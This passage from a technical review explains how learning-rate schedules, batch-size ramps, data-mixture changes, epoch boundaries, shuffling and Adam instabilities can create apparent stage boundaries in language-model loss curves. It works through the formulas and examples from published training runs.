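$$L_{\text{river}}(\eta k)+\tfrac{1}{2}(d-1)\,\eta s^2$$

The first term is the loss that gradient flow along the river would reach after a time $\eta k$, and the second is the height above the river. The one-parameter calculation gives $\tfrac{1}{4}$ for the constant in front, but the dependence on $\eta$ is the same. During decay, the second term follows the current learning rate, while the position along the river still follows the cumulative learning rate. The cumulative learning rate may therefore still measure progress along the river reasonably well, even though it failed to align the loss curves of runs with different warmups.

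To test the river-valley picture, Wen and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 25 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, then measured the loss along the straight line between the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens. The loss was lower in the middle than at the ends, as it would be if the two checkpoints sat on opposite hillsides. In a second run, they lowered the rate over the last 5 billion tokens, and the loss fell smoothly along the line from the first checkpoint to the second. Both results fit the picture, but any two noisy points in an ordinary bowl would also have lower loss between them, so the first result is better evidence that the checkpoints are noisy than that the loss surface has a river running through it.

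Wen and colleagues suggest that the landscape gets its shape from differences in how predictable tokens are. In their toy language, each sentence gives a city and then the name of a resident. At the best parameters, each city contributes a total curvature of $1-\sum_j P_j^2$, where $P_j$ is the share of residents with name $j$. A city where 95% of people have one name and 5% another contributes 0.095, and a city with ten equally common names contributes 0.9. Predictable tokens therefore form the flat river, and ambiguous tokens form the steep sides. In this toy setting, the model mainly learns the predictable names while the learning rate is constant, and improves its probabilities for the ambiguous ones during decay.

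If real models behave the same way, the drop in loss at decay reflects better predictions, especially where several continuations are plausible, and a test of those predictions would also show a boundary. But on Wen and colleagues' account, the schedule determines when that boundary appears, and the same improvement would come whenever the developers lowered the learning rate.

The proof depends on assumptions that a real model may not satisfy. When noise is included, it assumes that the river is straight, the noise acts only across it and the learning rate is small. It also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas most language models use Adam. Finally, it requires a gap between the curvature along the river and that in every other direction. Luo and colleagues derive similar loss curves from curvatures that spread continuously down to zero, with no gap. Without a gap, it isn't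 clear which directions count as river and which as hillside, and some directions would settle only partly during a short decay.

Decay may also do more than remove noise, through two processes that the fixed quadratic does not include. First, in Wen and colleagues' theory, the parameters keep moving downstream as the rate falls. To exploit this, they resumed training from decayed checkpoints instead of the last checkpoint before the decay, and reached a lower loss for the same computation. Second, a lower rate raises the limit on curvature, so the network can enter sharper regions that would be unstable at a high rate. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues found that preconditioned sharpness rose during decay, which suggests that networks do enter these regions.

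### Three schedules with the same final loss

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, give the most direct comparison of schedules. They trained a 0.1-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with cosine, linear and warmup-stable-decay schedules. With warmup-stable-decay, the loss stayed higher during the constant phase and dropped quickly when decay began, while the other two schedules spread the reduction over the run. All three runs ended with essentially the same validation loss and close benchmark scores. The two models without the steep drop therefore don't appear to have missed a period of learning, so the late boundary in this case is an effect of the schedule.

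The equality is probably not exact in general. Luo and colleagues searched for a schedule to minimise the final loss, and the one they found beat the cosine schedule by more than 0.02 nats in models of several sizes. The schedule can therefore have a small effect on the final loss as well as a large effect on the shape of the curve.

The larger, 1.9-billion-parameter model in Li and colleagues' report is harder to interpret at the same point because the developers raised the share of curated data when decay began. This combination is common. Kotha and Liang (2026) explain in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that developers put their most valuable data where the loss falls fastest.

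That model's scores on two multiple-choice exams, C-Eval and MMLU, also showed a rise that the schedule cannot explain. They hovered around 27 and 26 during the first trillion tokens, then rose to about 36 and 33 between 1 and 1.2 trillion, although the learning rate was constant and the data mixture had not changed. Li and colleagues have no firm explanation. Both exams offer four answers per question, so guessing would score about 25, and a gradual improvement could have stayed hidden until the model began to assign higher probability to the right answers than to the wrong ones. A continuous score on the saved checkpoints would help to distinguish that from a sudden change in the model.

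### Predicting the loss curve from the schedule

Several formulas predict a run's whole loss curve from its learning-rate schedule. They contain no term for stages of learning, so any bend they reproduce can be explained without one.

Tissue and colleagues add a term for decay to the usual power law:

$$L(t)=L_0+A\,S_1^{-\alpha}-C\,S_2$$

$$S_1=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\eta_i,\qquad S_2=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{k=1}^{i}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\,\lambda^{i-k}$$

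Here $S_1$ is the cumulative learning rate. $S_2$ adds up the reductions in the rate, each of which takes effect gradually over about $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps. With $\lambda=0.999$, as in their experiments, this is about 1,000 steps. The other letters are constants to fit. Using a constant and a cosine run of 20,000 steps each, for a model of 594 million parameters, they obtained

$$L=2.628+0.429\,S_1^{-0.550}-0.411\,S_2$$

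They then predicted the loss curves of 60,000-step runs with other schedules, including one that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. The average error was about 0.2%.

The fitted formula lets us split the drop at decay into its two parts. Take a 60,000-step run that holds the rate at 0.0002 for 54,000 steps and then lowers it linearly to zero. Over the last 6,000 steps, the power-law term falls by 0.003 nats and the decay term lowers the loss by another 0.069, so about 95% of the drop comes from the change in the rate. At a constant rate, the loss would have fallen by only about 0.007 over those steps.

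After a sudden cut in the learning rate, this formula makes the extra loss reduction approach its limit exponentially, just like the quadratic with a single curvature. Luo and colleagues found a longer tail. They cut the rate from 0.0003 to 0.00009 after 8,000 steps and compared the run with one at a constant rate, matching the two by cumulative learning rate. On the curve they fitted, about 60% of the reduction seen after 3,000 steps had already arrived within the first 100, and the rest came slowly. Their multi-power law builds this in:

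$$L(t)=L_0+A\,(S_1+S_W)^{-\alpha}-B\sum_{k=1}^{t}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\left[1-\left(C\eta_k^{-\nu}S_k+1\right)^{-\beta}\right]$$

$S_W$ is the sum of the learning rates over the warmup steps, $S_1$ is the sum over the steps after warmup, and $S_k$ is the sum from step $k$ onwards. For each reduction in the learning rate, the term in brackets grows from near zero towards one. The remaining letters are fitted constants.

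Luo and colleagues fitted both laws to a constant run, a cosine run and a run with one sudden cut, and tested them on schedules that the fit had not included. These were the mean absolute errors, in nats:

| Model parameters | Tissue and colleagues' law | Multi-power law |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0047 | 0.0039 |
| 100 million | 0.0068 | 0.0038 |
| 400 million | 0.0071 | 0.0053 |

The multi-power law accounted for at least 99.7% of the variance in each case. Changing only the seed moved the loss by about 0.001 (one standard deviation), so some of the fit's remaining error was systematic. The fit was also worse at higher peak learning rates.

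Luo and colleagues derive a law of nearly this form from many noisy quadratics together, assuming that the curvatures and the noise follow suitable power laws. In the small-step limit, the derivation gives the same $\eta s^2/4$ per direction as the calculation for one parameter. It does not produce the factor $\eta_k^{-\nu}$. They suspect that this factor reflects a change in the landscape itself when the learning rate changes, which would be another sign that decay does more than remove noise.

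Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, reach a similar curve without fitting a language model. They use a guarantee for stochastic gradient descent on convex problems, in which the loss has a single bowl-like shape. Let $D$ be the distance from the starting point to the minimum and $G$ a limit on the typical size of the gradient. Let $R_k$ be the sum of the learning rates from step $k$ to the last step $T$, and $Q_k$ the sum of their squares over the same steps. The expected excess loss after $T$ steps is then at most

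$$\frac{D^2+G^2Q_1}{2R_1}+\frac{G^2}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\frac{\eta_k\,Q_k}{R_k\,R_{k+1}}$$

When they plotted this bound for a warmup-stable-decay schedule, it stayed high and then dropped suddenly during decay, much like the measured loss of a 210-million-parameter Llama model. An upper bound could have this shape even if the loss did not, so they also computed a lower bound on the worst-case loss and found the same drop. They saw it again when they ran gradient descent on a convex problem with only two parameters. There are no abilities to learn in such a problem, so a sudden drop in loss during decay is not by itself evidence that a model has gained a new ability. The drop was clear only when the gradients did not shrink towards zero, as in language-model training, where gradient noise persists.

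Schaipp and colleagues compare the shapes of the curves but do not report a prediction error, which is available for the two fitted laws. Their bound also applies to plain gradient descent, while they trained their language models with AdamW. It was still accurate enough to be useful. They used it to adapt the schedule of a run extended from 50,000 to 100,000 steps, cutting the learning rate after 40,000 steps to 0.525 of its previous value. The loss dropped suddenly at the cut, as predicted, but then fell more slowly than expected. The adapted schedules ended with a loss about 0.01 nats lower than schedules that kept the original rate, which would have needed about 6,000 more steps to match it.

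The size of the drop also depends on the size of the model and on what a researcher measures. In Tissue and colleagues' experiments, the drop was larger in larger models. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) applies the same decay term to models trained on text and images. In those models, the gain from decay grew with model size for ordinary text but stayed about the same for captions. The same schedule change can therefore produce a much larger boundary in one loss curve than in another.

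These laws are useful for checking late boundaries in the average loss. If a bend is no larger than the one a law predicts, the schedule is enough to explain it. The laws are much less useful for early boundaries, because Tissue and colleagues treat the learning rate as constant during warmup and Luo and colleagues begin after warmup. They can also miss a real change in a narrow ability if it moves the average loss by less than the error of about 0.005 nats.

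### Curvature, gradients and weights

Measures of a network's internal state are as prone to spurious stage boundaries as the loss. Preconditioned sharpness rises during decay, as already noted, and the sizes of the gradients and weights also change with the learning rate. In Tissue and colleagues' runs, the curve of the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) had much the same shape as the learning-rate schedule, falling when the rate fell.

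In very long runs the gradient norm can do the opposite. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, trained a 120-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens with a cosine schedule, and its gradient norm more than doubled towards the end. He traces this to weight decay, the slight shrinking of the weights at each step, in layers followed by normalisation. Normalisation cancels the scale of such a layer's weights $w$, so the gradient $g$ is always at right angles to them. With plain gradient descent and weight decay of strength $\gamma$, Pythagoras' theorem gives

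$$\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2=(1-\eta\gamma)^2\lVert w_t\rVert^2+\eta^2\lVert g_t\rVert^2$$

The first term shrinks the weights and the second makes them grow. For small $\eta\gamma$ they balance when

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}=\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma}{\eta}}$$

When the learning rate falls to a hundredth of its peak, the target for this ratio therefore rises tenfold. The actual ratio rises less than tenfold, because a low learning rate also slows the adjustment. Defazio's argument for AdamW is similar but more approximate.

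He then tested the explanation by scaling the weight decay with the learning rate, so that $\eta$ cancels from the ratio. The gradient norm rose much less, the weight norm stopped shrinking rapidly and the loss was lower. The end of training could have passed for a separate stage on the original plots, but most of that apparent stage disappeared with this change to one term of the optimiser. In an image classifier, the same correction removed the final jump in the gradient norm but left a slow rise throughout training, which has some other cause.

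The length of their runs probably explains why Tissue and colleagues saw the gradient norm fall. The balance takes about $1/(2\eta\gamma)$ steps to reach. With their learning rate of 0.0002 and weight decay of 0.1, this is 25,000 steps, more than their shorter runs lasted. Defazio's run had nearly 800,000 steps and a higher learning rate, so it had ample time to reach the balance before the rate fell. He also notes that a run of 10 billion tokens is too short to show the effect.

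These changes matter for training maps, which depend partly on the overall size of the weights. If the weights shrink near the end of a run, a hidden Markov model could add a state there. A constant learning rate is not a complete safeguard. In layers followed by normalisation, larger weights reduce the effect of each update, so the effective learning rate can drift while the nominal one stays fixed. *ScheduleFree+* (2026), which covers a method that averages the parameters over time and needs no learning-rate decay, reports that the gradient norm more than doubled during training with a weight decay of 0.05 and was steadier with 0.002.

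### Batch-size ramps

Many developers start with small batches and enlarge them during training. This lowers the noise and also increases the number of tokens per step. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a ramp from 2,048 to 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens, which raises each step from 16.8 to 33.6 million tokens. If the loss falls by the same amount per token throughout, its slope per step doubles over the ramp, so a curve plotted against steps bends downwards even though the model is learning no more efficiently from each token.

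A change in batch size also shifts the step at which events occur. Suppose the batch doubles from 1 to 2 million tokens at step 10,000, and a model acquires some ability after 14 billion tokens. The ability appears at step 12,000 instead of step 14,000. Plotting against tokens removes this shift for changes that depend on the amount of text, but it introduces a bend in the curves for changes that depend more on the number of updates.

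*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) shows how far steps and tokens can diverge. A run with a growing batch took 43% fewer steps than a run that kept the small batch, and ended at a slightly lower loss. Its loss was lower by 0.017 nats before the final learning-rate decay and by 0.005 after it. The noisy quadratic would suggest this narrowing, because the run with larger batches had less noise for the decay to remove. A third run used large batches from the start and took 75% fewer steps. It had the highest loss of the three after the decay, though not before. Comparing checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase would therefore have given a misleading ranking. Annealing each checkpoint before measuring it would avoid this.

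For induction heads, the onset formula from Aoyama and colleagues, given earlier, amounts to a measure of training progress between steps and tokens. It counts each update as $B^{0.37}C^{0.62}$, where $B$ is the batch size and $C$ the passage length. The heads begin to form when the total reaches $e^{13.26}$, or about 574,000.

We can use this total to estimate the effect of changing the batch size during training. With passages of 1,024 tokens and a constant batch size of 16, the formula places the transition at about step 2,800, after 46 million tokens. If the batch size jumps to 128 at step 1,000, each later update adds more to the total, which reaches 574,000 at about step 1,830, after about 126 million tokens. The transition would then come nearly 1,000 steps earlier but 80 million tokens later, so its position would shift whether training is measured in steps or in tokens. However,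 Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch size constant within each run, so adding up updates with different batch sizes is an extrapolation that still needs testing.

Batch size can also affect how abrupt the transition looks. In their experiments, it had no consistent effect on how steeply the induction score rose per update, but larger batches use more tokens per update, so the same rise would look more gradual on a token axis.

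The formula predicts the direction of a shift more reliably than its size. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but the models ranged from 50 million to 7 billion parameters and from about 500 to 2 million tokens per update. Correlation can be high across such a wide range even when some individual errors are sizeable. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula places the transition about an eighth too early at a batch size of 16 and about a third too late at 128.

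## Changes in the training data and its order

The training loss depends on both the model and the text in the current batch. Code is often easier to predict than prose, so when a run switches from web text to code, the loss can fall before the parameters change. Training on the new data then changes the model, and developers often introduce this data just as the learning rate starts to fall. A drop in the loss may therefore come partly from measuring it on easier text, partly from what the model learns from the new data, and partly from the learning-rate decay itself.

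### How a new mixture moves the loss

If source $i$ supplies a share $p_i$ of the tokens and the model's average loss on that source is $\ell_i$, the expected training loss is

$$L=\sum_i p_i\,\ell_i$$

Suppose a run uses 70% web text, on which the model's loss is 2.6 nats, and 30% code, on which it is 1.2. The training loss is $0.7\times2.6+0.3\times1.2=2.18$. If the developers switch to 40% web text and 60% code, the expected loss of the next batch is 1.76. The loss falls by 0.42 nats in one step without any change in the parameters. This is about six times the drop at learning-rate decay in the earlier example of a 60,000-step run.

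When the shares change to $p_i'=p_i+\Delta p_i$ and the source losses change by $\Delta\ell_i$, the total splits into two parts:

$$\Delta L=\sum_i \Delta p_i\,\ell_i+\sum_i p_i'\,\Delta\ell_i$$

The first sum is the measurement effect and the second is the change in the model. Anyone who has logged the loss for each source separately, or measured it on a fixed evaluation set, can calculate both.

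A gradual change of mixture is harder to recognise. If the developers move to the new shares evenly over 10,000 steps, the loss falls by an extra 0.042 nats per thousand steps during those steps. The plot shows what looks like a period of faster learning, with a corner at each end, instead of a jump.

The model's own response to the new mixture takes time. Take a single parameter $x$ with a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ on web text and $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2$ on code. The best value of $x$ for a mixture equals the share of code, so it moves from 0.3 to 0.6 at the switch. The losses are then:

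| | Web text | Code | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 0.045 | 0.245 | 0.105 |
| Immediately after it | 0.045 | 0.245 | 0.165 |
| Once $x$ has settled | 0.180 | 0.080 | 0.120 |

Here neither of the separate losses changes at the switch, and afterwards the model gets better at code and worse at web text. The training loss, however, jumps up and then partly recovers, which could be mistaken for a disturbance followed by a new period of learning. At a learning rate of 0.1, $x$ covers about two thirds of the distance in 10 steps. At 0.01 it needs about 100, so new data introduced late in a learning-rate decay may have little effect on the model.

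### New data and benchmark scores

Two runs by Li and colleagues show how much a small change in the data can matter. Both started from the same checkpoint of the 1.9-billion-parameter model and trained for 50,000 steps while the learning rate fell. The only difference was that one run included 7% instruction data (requests paired with answers).

| Benchmark | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
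|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 42.75 | 59.57 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 63.21 | 57.80 |

The schedule cannot explain these differences, because the two runs shared it. Li and colleagues treat the second model's higher scores as partly inflated, since instruction data resembles the test questions. The lower HellaSwag score is also evidence against a general improvement. When a benchmark score jumps after a change of data, the cause may be that the new data has a format similar to the test's.

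Familiarity with a format can also lower a score. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, accidentally included test questions from GSM8K in the final phase of training a 32-billion-parameter model. The model then scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on a widely used prompt, but its performance looked much more reasonable on prompts in the style of the leaked questions. The widely used prompt includes calculation tags that the leaked versions lack, and the model had learned to assign very low probability to those tags. A researcher who used only that prompt might have concluded that the model had lost the ability to do arithmetic.

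### When the data and the learning rate change together

Developers rarely change the training data without changing something else at the same time. In its earlier 8-billion-parameter run, Marin changed both the data mixture and the direction of the learning rate three times. The team added better text during a first decay, raised the rate again with a new web corpus when more computing time became available, and added more datasets during a second decay. Because the data and the learning rate changed together, none of these transitions can by itself isolate the effect of the data.

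*MiniLingua* attributes the sharp late drop in its loss to better data. The developers raised the share of high-quality text to 30% when the final learning-rate decay began. The new text may well have lowered the loss, at least through the mixture effect. But a similar drop also appears when the learning rate decays and the data stay the same, so the curve does not support attributing the whole drop to the data. The schedule's contribution can't be estimated reliably either, because the paper gives conflicting values for the learning rate in the stable phase.

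Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, are more cautious about a similar drop in loss. They trained a Tamil-first model on 43.5 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, then on another 6.5 billion while the rate fell to a tenth of that value. When the rate began to fall, they also doubled the passage length to 8,192 tokens and changed the data mixture. The share of one Tamil web corpus rose from 9.2% to 25.8%, and instruction data, absent until then, made up 23%. They conclude that the loss curve cannot show how much each of the three changes contributed to the drop.

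The last validation loss before the data change was 2.441, and the first one after it, 1,000 steps later, was 2.080. The learning rate had fallen by only 7% by then, so decay can hardly account for the difference of 0.36 nats. Most of it probably comes from the change in text, especially since Kumaresan and colleagues used a different held-out set for each stage and warn that the two values are not comparable. Over the rest of the decay, the loss fell further to 1.903 on a single held-out set. This later fall could come from the lower learning rate, from learning on the new data, or from both.

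Varying the schedule and the data independently is a better way to separate their effects. Li and colleagues did this with four runs, using a cosine and a warmup-stable-decay schedule, each with and without a larger share of curated text in the last tenth of training. Warmup-stable-decay with the extra curated text had the highest average score over six benchmarks, at 38.10. With the cosine schedule, the extra curated text lowered the score slightly. The effect of the data therefore depended on the schedule, so the gain can't be divided into a fixed share for each. However, each combination was run only once, so the small decline under the cosine schedule could be noise.

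Li and colleagues suggest that the learning rate in the cosine run had fallen too low for the model to adapt to the new text. The arithmetic makes this plausible. In the schedules they illustrate, the rate ends at a tenth of its peak, and the cosine schedule has already fallen to 12% of the peak when the last tenth of training begins. If the other schedule falls linearly over that period, its cumulative learning rate on the curated text is about five times that of the cosine schedule.

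### Loss can fall fastest where the data matter least

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tested where in a run new data has the most effect. They trained ten models of 610 million parameters, each on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion of a code-rich mixture, and placed the code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. The learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps. The model that learned code best had seen the code-rich text before the drop, although the steady fall in training loss after the drop suggested that the last steps were the best place for valuable data.

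The optimiser offers a partial explanation. With AdamW, the final weights are a weighted sum of all the updates, in which the update at step $i$ has the coefficient

$$c_i=\eta_i\gamma\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\gamma)$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay. An update just after a hundredfold cut in the rate therefore counts about a hundredth as much as one just before it. Very early updates also lose influence, partly because the loss surface has changed since the model made them. Bergsma and colleagues measured what remains by running the finished model on its old training batches, in order. In each of the three schedules they tested, the best place for the code-rich text was where this re-evaluated loss was lowest. In the run with the sudden cut, then, the steep part of the loss curve was not the period in which the model learned most from what it was reading.

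Later work extends this to data that enters gradually. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) covers more than 250 runs, many of them with a 630-million-parameter model that had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. The model trained on another 21 billion tokens, a fixed share of which was mathematical text. Starting the mathematics early and mixing it with web text worked better when the learning rate fell throughout this second period, while keeping all the mathematics for the end worked better when the rate stayed constant.

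Decay favours the early start because later steps have smaller learning rates. Suppose that mathematics makes up 10% of the tokens and the rate falls linearly from $\eta$ to zero over $T$ steps. The cumulative learning rate over the mathematics is $0.005\,\eta T$ if it all comes at the end and $0.05\,\eta T$, ten times as much, if it is spread evenly. At a constant rate, both arrangements get $0.1\,\eta T$, so the early start loses this advantage. According to the paper's analysis of a noisy quadratic, putting the mathematics last then works better because its updates remove noise that built up earlier in the parameters specific to mathematics.

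Final loss on mathematics was lowest when the learning-rate decay began well after the mathematical text was introduced. In all 19 comparisons, the best decay took up only the last 10–40% of the period with mathematical text. When a quarter of the tokens were mathematical and the switch was abrupt, the best tested schedule began its decay about 3 billion tokens after the switch. Delaying the decay would also help anyone studying stages, because the data and the learning rate would then produce separate boundaries.

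An abrupt switch in training data can change how a model works internally. Some of these experiments used mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, or experts. When mathematics was added all at once, the penalty that discourages the router from overusing a few experts spiked sharply. Adding it gradually largely avoided the spike, even at the same constant learning rate. The ranking of experts by how many tokens they received also changed considerably after the abrupt switch. The spike therefore accompanied a real reorganisation of the router, but the switch in data determined when it happened.

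### Sorted data and a shared training map

A developer can also change the order of the data without changing its content. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on the same 300 billion tokens in four orders. One order was random, and the other three sorted the passages by the typical age at which people learn their words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. They also trained a billion-parameter model on two of the orders.

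Sorting also changes the mixture of sources during training. In the word-frequency order, code from GitHub and posts from StackExchange came mostly early, and general web pages mostly late. Passages with higher scores on any of the three sorting measures also tended to have higher loss under trained models, with average correlations between 0.62 and 0.76. The text in a sorted run therefore tends to get harder to predict, which pushes the training loss up regardless of what the model has learned.

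Training maps avoid this measurement effect because they use only the weights. Elgaar and Amiri fitted one hidden Markov model to the 14-million-parameter runs with all four data orders, using the 14 weight statistics described earlier. A five-state model scored best on two standard criteria. The runs went through the same sequence of states but spent different amounts of time in each. For example, the word-frequency runs stayed longer in the second state, and the runs with the other two sorted orders stayed longer in the third. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that the order of the data changes how long the phases last without creating new ones.

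All the runs used the same learning-rate schedule, batch size and optimiser, but the transitions happened at different times, so the schedule alone does not determine their timing. It may still be responsible for the sequence of states. Under a shared schedule, the weights may grow and spread out in much the same way whatever the order of the text, and a hidden Markov model can divide such smooth growth into states, as it did with Hu and colleagues' image classifier. Ruling this out would require repeating the four data orders with a different schedule, preferably a constant learning rate, and checking whether the same states return.

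Models that share a map can still learn different things. One grammar test measures how often a model prefers the correct sentence in a pair that differs in the use of phrases such as "at least", so guessing scores 50%. Two models with 14 million parameters went through the same five-state map, but the one trained on data in random order chose correctly 61.9% of the time and the one trained in word-frequency order only 35.5%, which means the second usually preferred the incorrect sentence.

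Data order had a clearer effect late in training. In models of up to 160 million parameters, random order caused a few directions to suddenly dominate the matrix that produces the token scores. This did not happen in the sorted runs. The loss of the small models trained in random order also got worse at about the same time, so this boundary reflects more than a change in the weights. This late change was largely absent at 410 million parameters and in most of the small-model runs that stopped at 10 to 60 billion tokens. A late boundary found in one small model may therefore depend on the model's size, data order and run length.

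### Epoch ends

Boundaries can also appear without a planned change. Training loss often drops at the start of a new epoch, or pass through the dataset. Liu and Ma (2024), in *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon*, reproduced this with small BERT models trained on Wikipedia text. The loss fell sharply at the start of each epoch and then rose gradually until the next, although the overall trend was downwards. This sawtooth pattern was more pronounced in larger models and when Adam averaged the squared gradients over fewer steps.

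The sawtooth pattern almost vanished when the program kept the same order in every epoch, and vanished completely when it drew each batch at random from the whole dataset, so that there were no epochs. To test whether the effect needs a neural network, Liu and Ma used Adam to minimise the sum of 10,000 simple quadratic functions, using one function at a time. The sawtooth returned, and it became much stronger when they reversed the order after each epoch.

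Much of the change in loss within an epoch follows from how long ago the model last saw each example. If the data is reshuffled every epoch, an example at the start of an epoch last appeared half an epoch ago on average, and one at the end last appeared one and a half epochs ago. If the model does better on examples it has seen recently, the loss will be low at the start of the epoch and rise from there.

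| Order of the examples | Average time since last seen, from start to end of an epoch | Sawtooth in the quadratic problem |
|---|---|---|
| New shuffle each epoch | 0.5 to 1.5 epochs | yes |
| Same order each epoch | always 1 epoch | no |
| Reversed each epoch | 0 to 2 epochs | much stronger |
| Random draws with replacement | does not vary with position | no |

This calculation fits all four results, including the last, for which Liu and Ma have no definite explanation. It does not account for the influence of Adam's settings, which they attribute to the way Adam rescales each update. Rescaling can turn an update in a direction that raises the loss on later examples.

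The sawtooth is a property of the training loss. A drop at the start of an epoch means that the model remembers recent examples, not necessarily that it has gained a new ability. Many large runs use most of their text only once, but they can still show this pattern. Kumaresan and colleagues repeated some curated Tamil sources up to four times and the Tamil web text about 2.2 times, so a run can contain the ends of several epochs over individual sources even if it never repeats the whole dataset.

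### A poor shuffle

In Marin's 32-billion-parameter run described above, the training loss moved to a different level near step 190,000 and stayed there, while the validation loss did not change. A lasting shift like this normally follows a change in the data mixture, but the mixture had been constant. The learning rate had also completed 94% of its final linear decay, so a sudden large change in the model would have been surprising.

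Marin's developers suspected the shuffle. To save memory, the program did not store a shuffled list but calculated the position of each example from a formula. For a dataset of $N$ examples, the example at place $x$ in the new order was the one stored at

$$p(x)=(ax+b)\bmod N$$

This visits every example exactly once if $a$ and $N$ have no common factor, but the result need not be well mixed. Suppose there are a million examples and $a$ is 7. Each batch of 1,000 then comes from about 7,000 neighbouring examples, and the run moves through the whole dataset in storage order every 143 batches. If the dataset keeps similar texts together, the loss will rise and fall as training moves from one kind of text to the next. This can happen even when the proportions of the sources stay constant, because the uneven mixing is within each source.

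The developers went back to step 160,000 and repeated the final phase with a Feistel shuffle, which mixes the digits of each position in several rounds and leaves much less of the original order. They kept the learning-rate schedule, and the shift disappeared. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) attributes this entirely to the new shuffle. The experiment is not quite conclusive, because the second attempt also replaced the mathematical data and added Python code partway through. Still, the steady validation loss in the first attempt is strong evidence that the order of the training text caused the shift.

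### Longer passages and responses

Changing the passage length can shift the loss in the same way as changing the mixture. Later tokens are usually easier to predict because the model has more context. Suppose a model's average loss is 2.20 nats over the first 4,096 tokens of a passage and 2.12 over the next 4,096. Doubling the passage length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens then lowers the average loss from 2.20 to 2.16 without any change in the model, if it can already handle longer passages.

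The effect in *Agaram 2.5B* was probably limited. Only 20% of the tokens in the first stage belonged to documents longer than 4,096 tokens, and the model could not use text from one document to predict another. The longer passages would therefore have helped mainly with those long documents and with shorter ones previously split by a passage boundary. Kumaresan and colleagues also halved the number of passages per step, which kept each step at about 524,000 tokens, so batch size was not a further confounder.

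Suppose a model is learning to solve problems by reinforcement learning, and 10% of its answers are marked wrong because they reach the limit on response length. If 60% of those answers would have been right with more room, raising the limit can add 6 percentage points to measured accuracy at the next step. Average response length also jumps, and the two changes together could easily look as if the model had found a better way to reason.

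*Train Long, Think Short* (2025) describes the opposite procedure, in which the length budget shrinks during a 600-step run. One schedule cuts the budget to 70% of its previous value every 150 steps, and another cuts it to about 86% every 75 steps. Both end at roughly a third of the starting budget. Under the first schedule, breaks in response length at steps 150, 300 and 450 would simply reflect the budget cuts. The timing of the cuts also affected the final model. A version with a single cut at step 300 scored 86.8% on GSM8K, about the same as the best schedules, but only 9.8% on MATH500, which has harder problems.

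## Loss spikes and unstable optimisation

In a loss spike, the loss jumps suddenly and usually returns to its earlier trend within tens or hundreds of steps. Unlike changes to the schedule or data, spikes are unplanned, so the training recipe doesn't indicate when to expect one. Many spikes start in the optimiser, which can become unstable even when the learning rate and the data stay the same.

### How Adam produces a spike

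For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient $g_t$ and another of its square:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, which matters only early in training, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A gradient is in effect multiplied by $\eta/\sqrt{v}$, so this effective step size grows whenever recent gradients have been small, even if $\eta$ is constant.

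Training is stable only while the curvature, after this rescaling, stays below the limit given earlier. Past the first few steps and without weight decay, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, write that limit as

$$\lambda_{\max}(\hat H_t)<\frac{2}{\eta},\qquad \hat H_t=\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}\right)H_t$$

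where $H_t$ is the Hessian. For the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ and $\beta_1=0.9$, this means that $\eta/\sqrt{v}$ must stay below 38. In their experiments on this loss, the spike came when the ratio reached about 38, whatever the learning rate. A lower rate therefore only delays the spike until $v$ has fallen further.

The same loss, whose gradient equals $\theta$, gives a small example of this sequence with $\eta=0.01$, $\beta_2=0.99$ and $\beta_1=0$. Without momentum, stability requires $\sqrt{v}>\eta/2=0.005$. Once training has brought $\theta$ down to a millionth, the new gradients are too small to affect $v$, which shrinks by 1% per step until $\sqrt{v}$ drops below 0.005. From then on, each step overshoots the minimum and leaves $\theta$ slightly farther from it.

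Adam responds by raising $v$, but $v$ increases only when $g_t^2$ exceeds it. Ten steps after the crossing, $\theta$ has grown by about 70%, and its gradient is still far too small to raise $v$. The gradient takes about 40 steps to overtake $\sqrt{v}$, and by then $\theta$ has grown about 4,000-fold and the loss about 16 million-fold. $v$ then rises, which shortens the steps until the loss can fall again.

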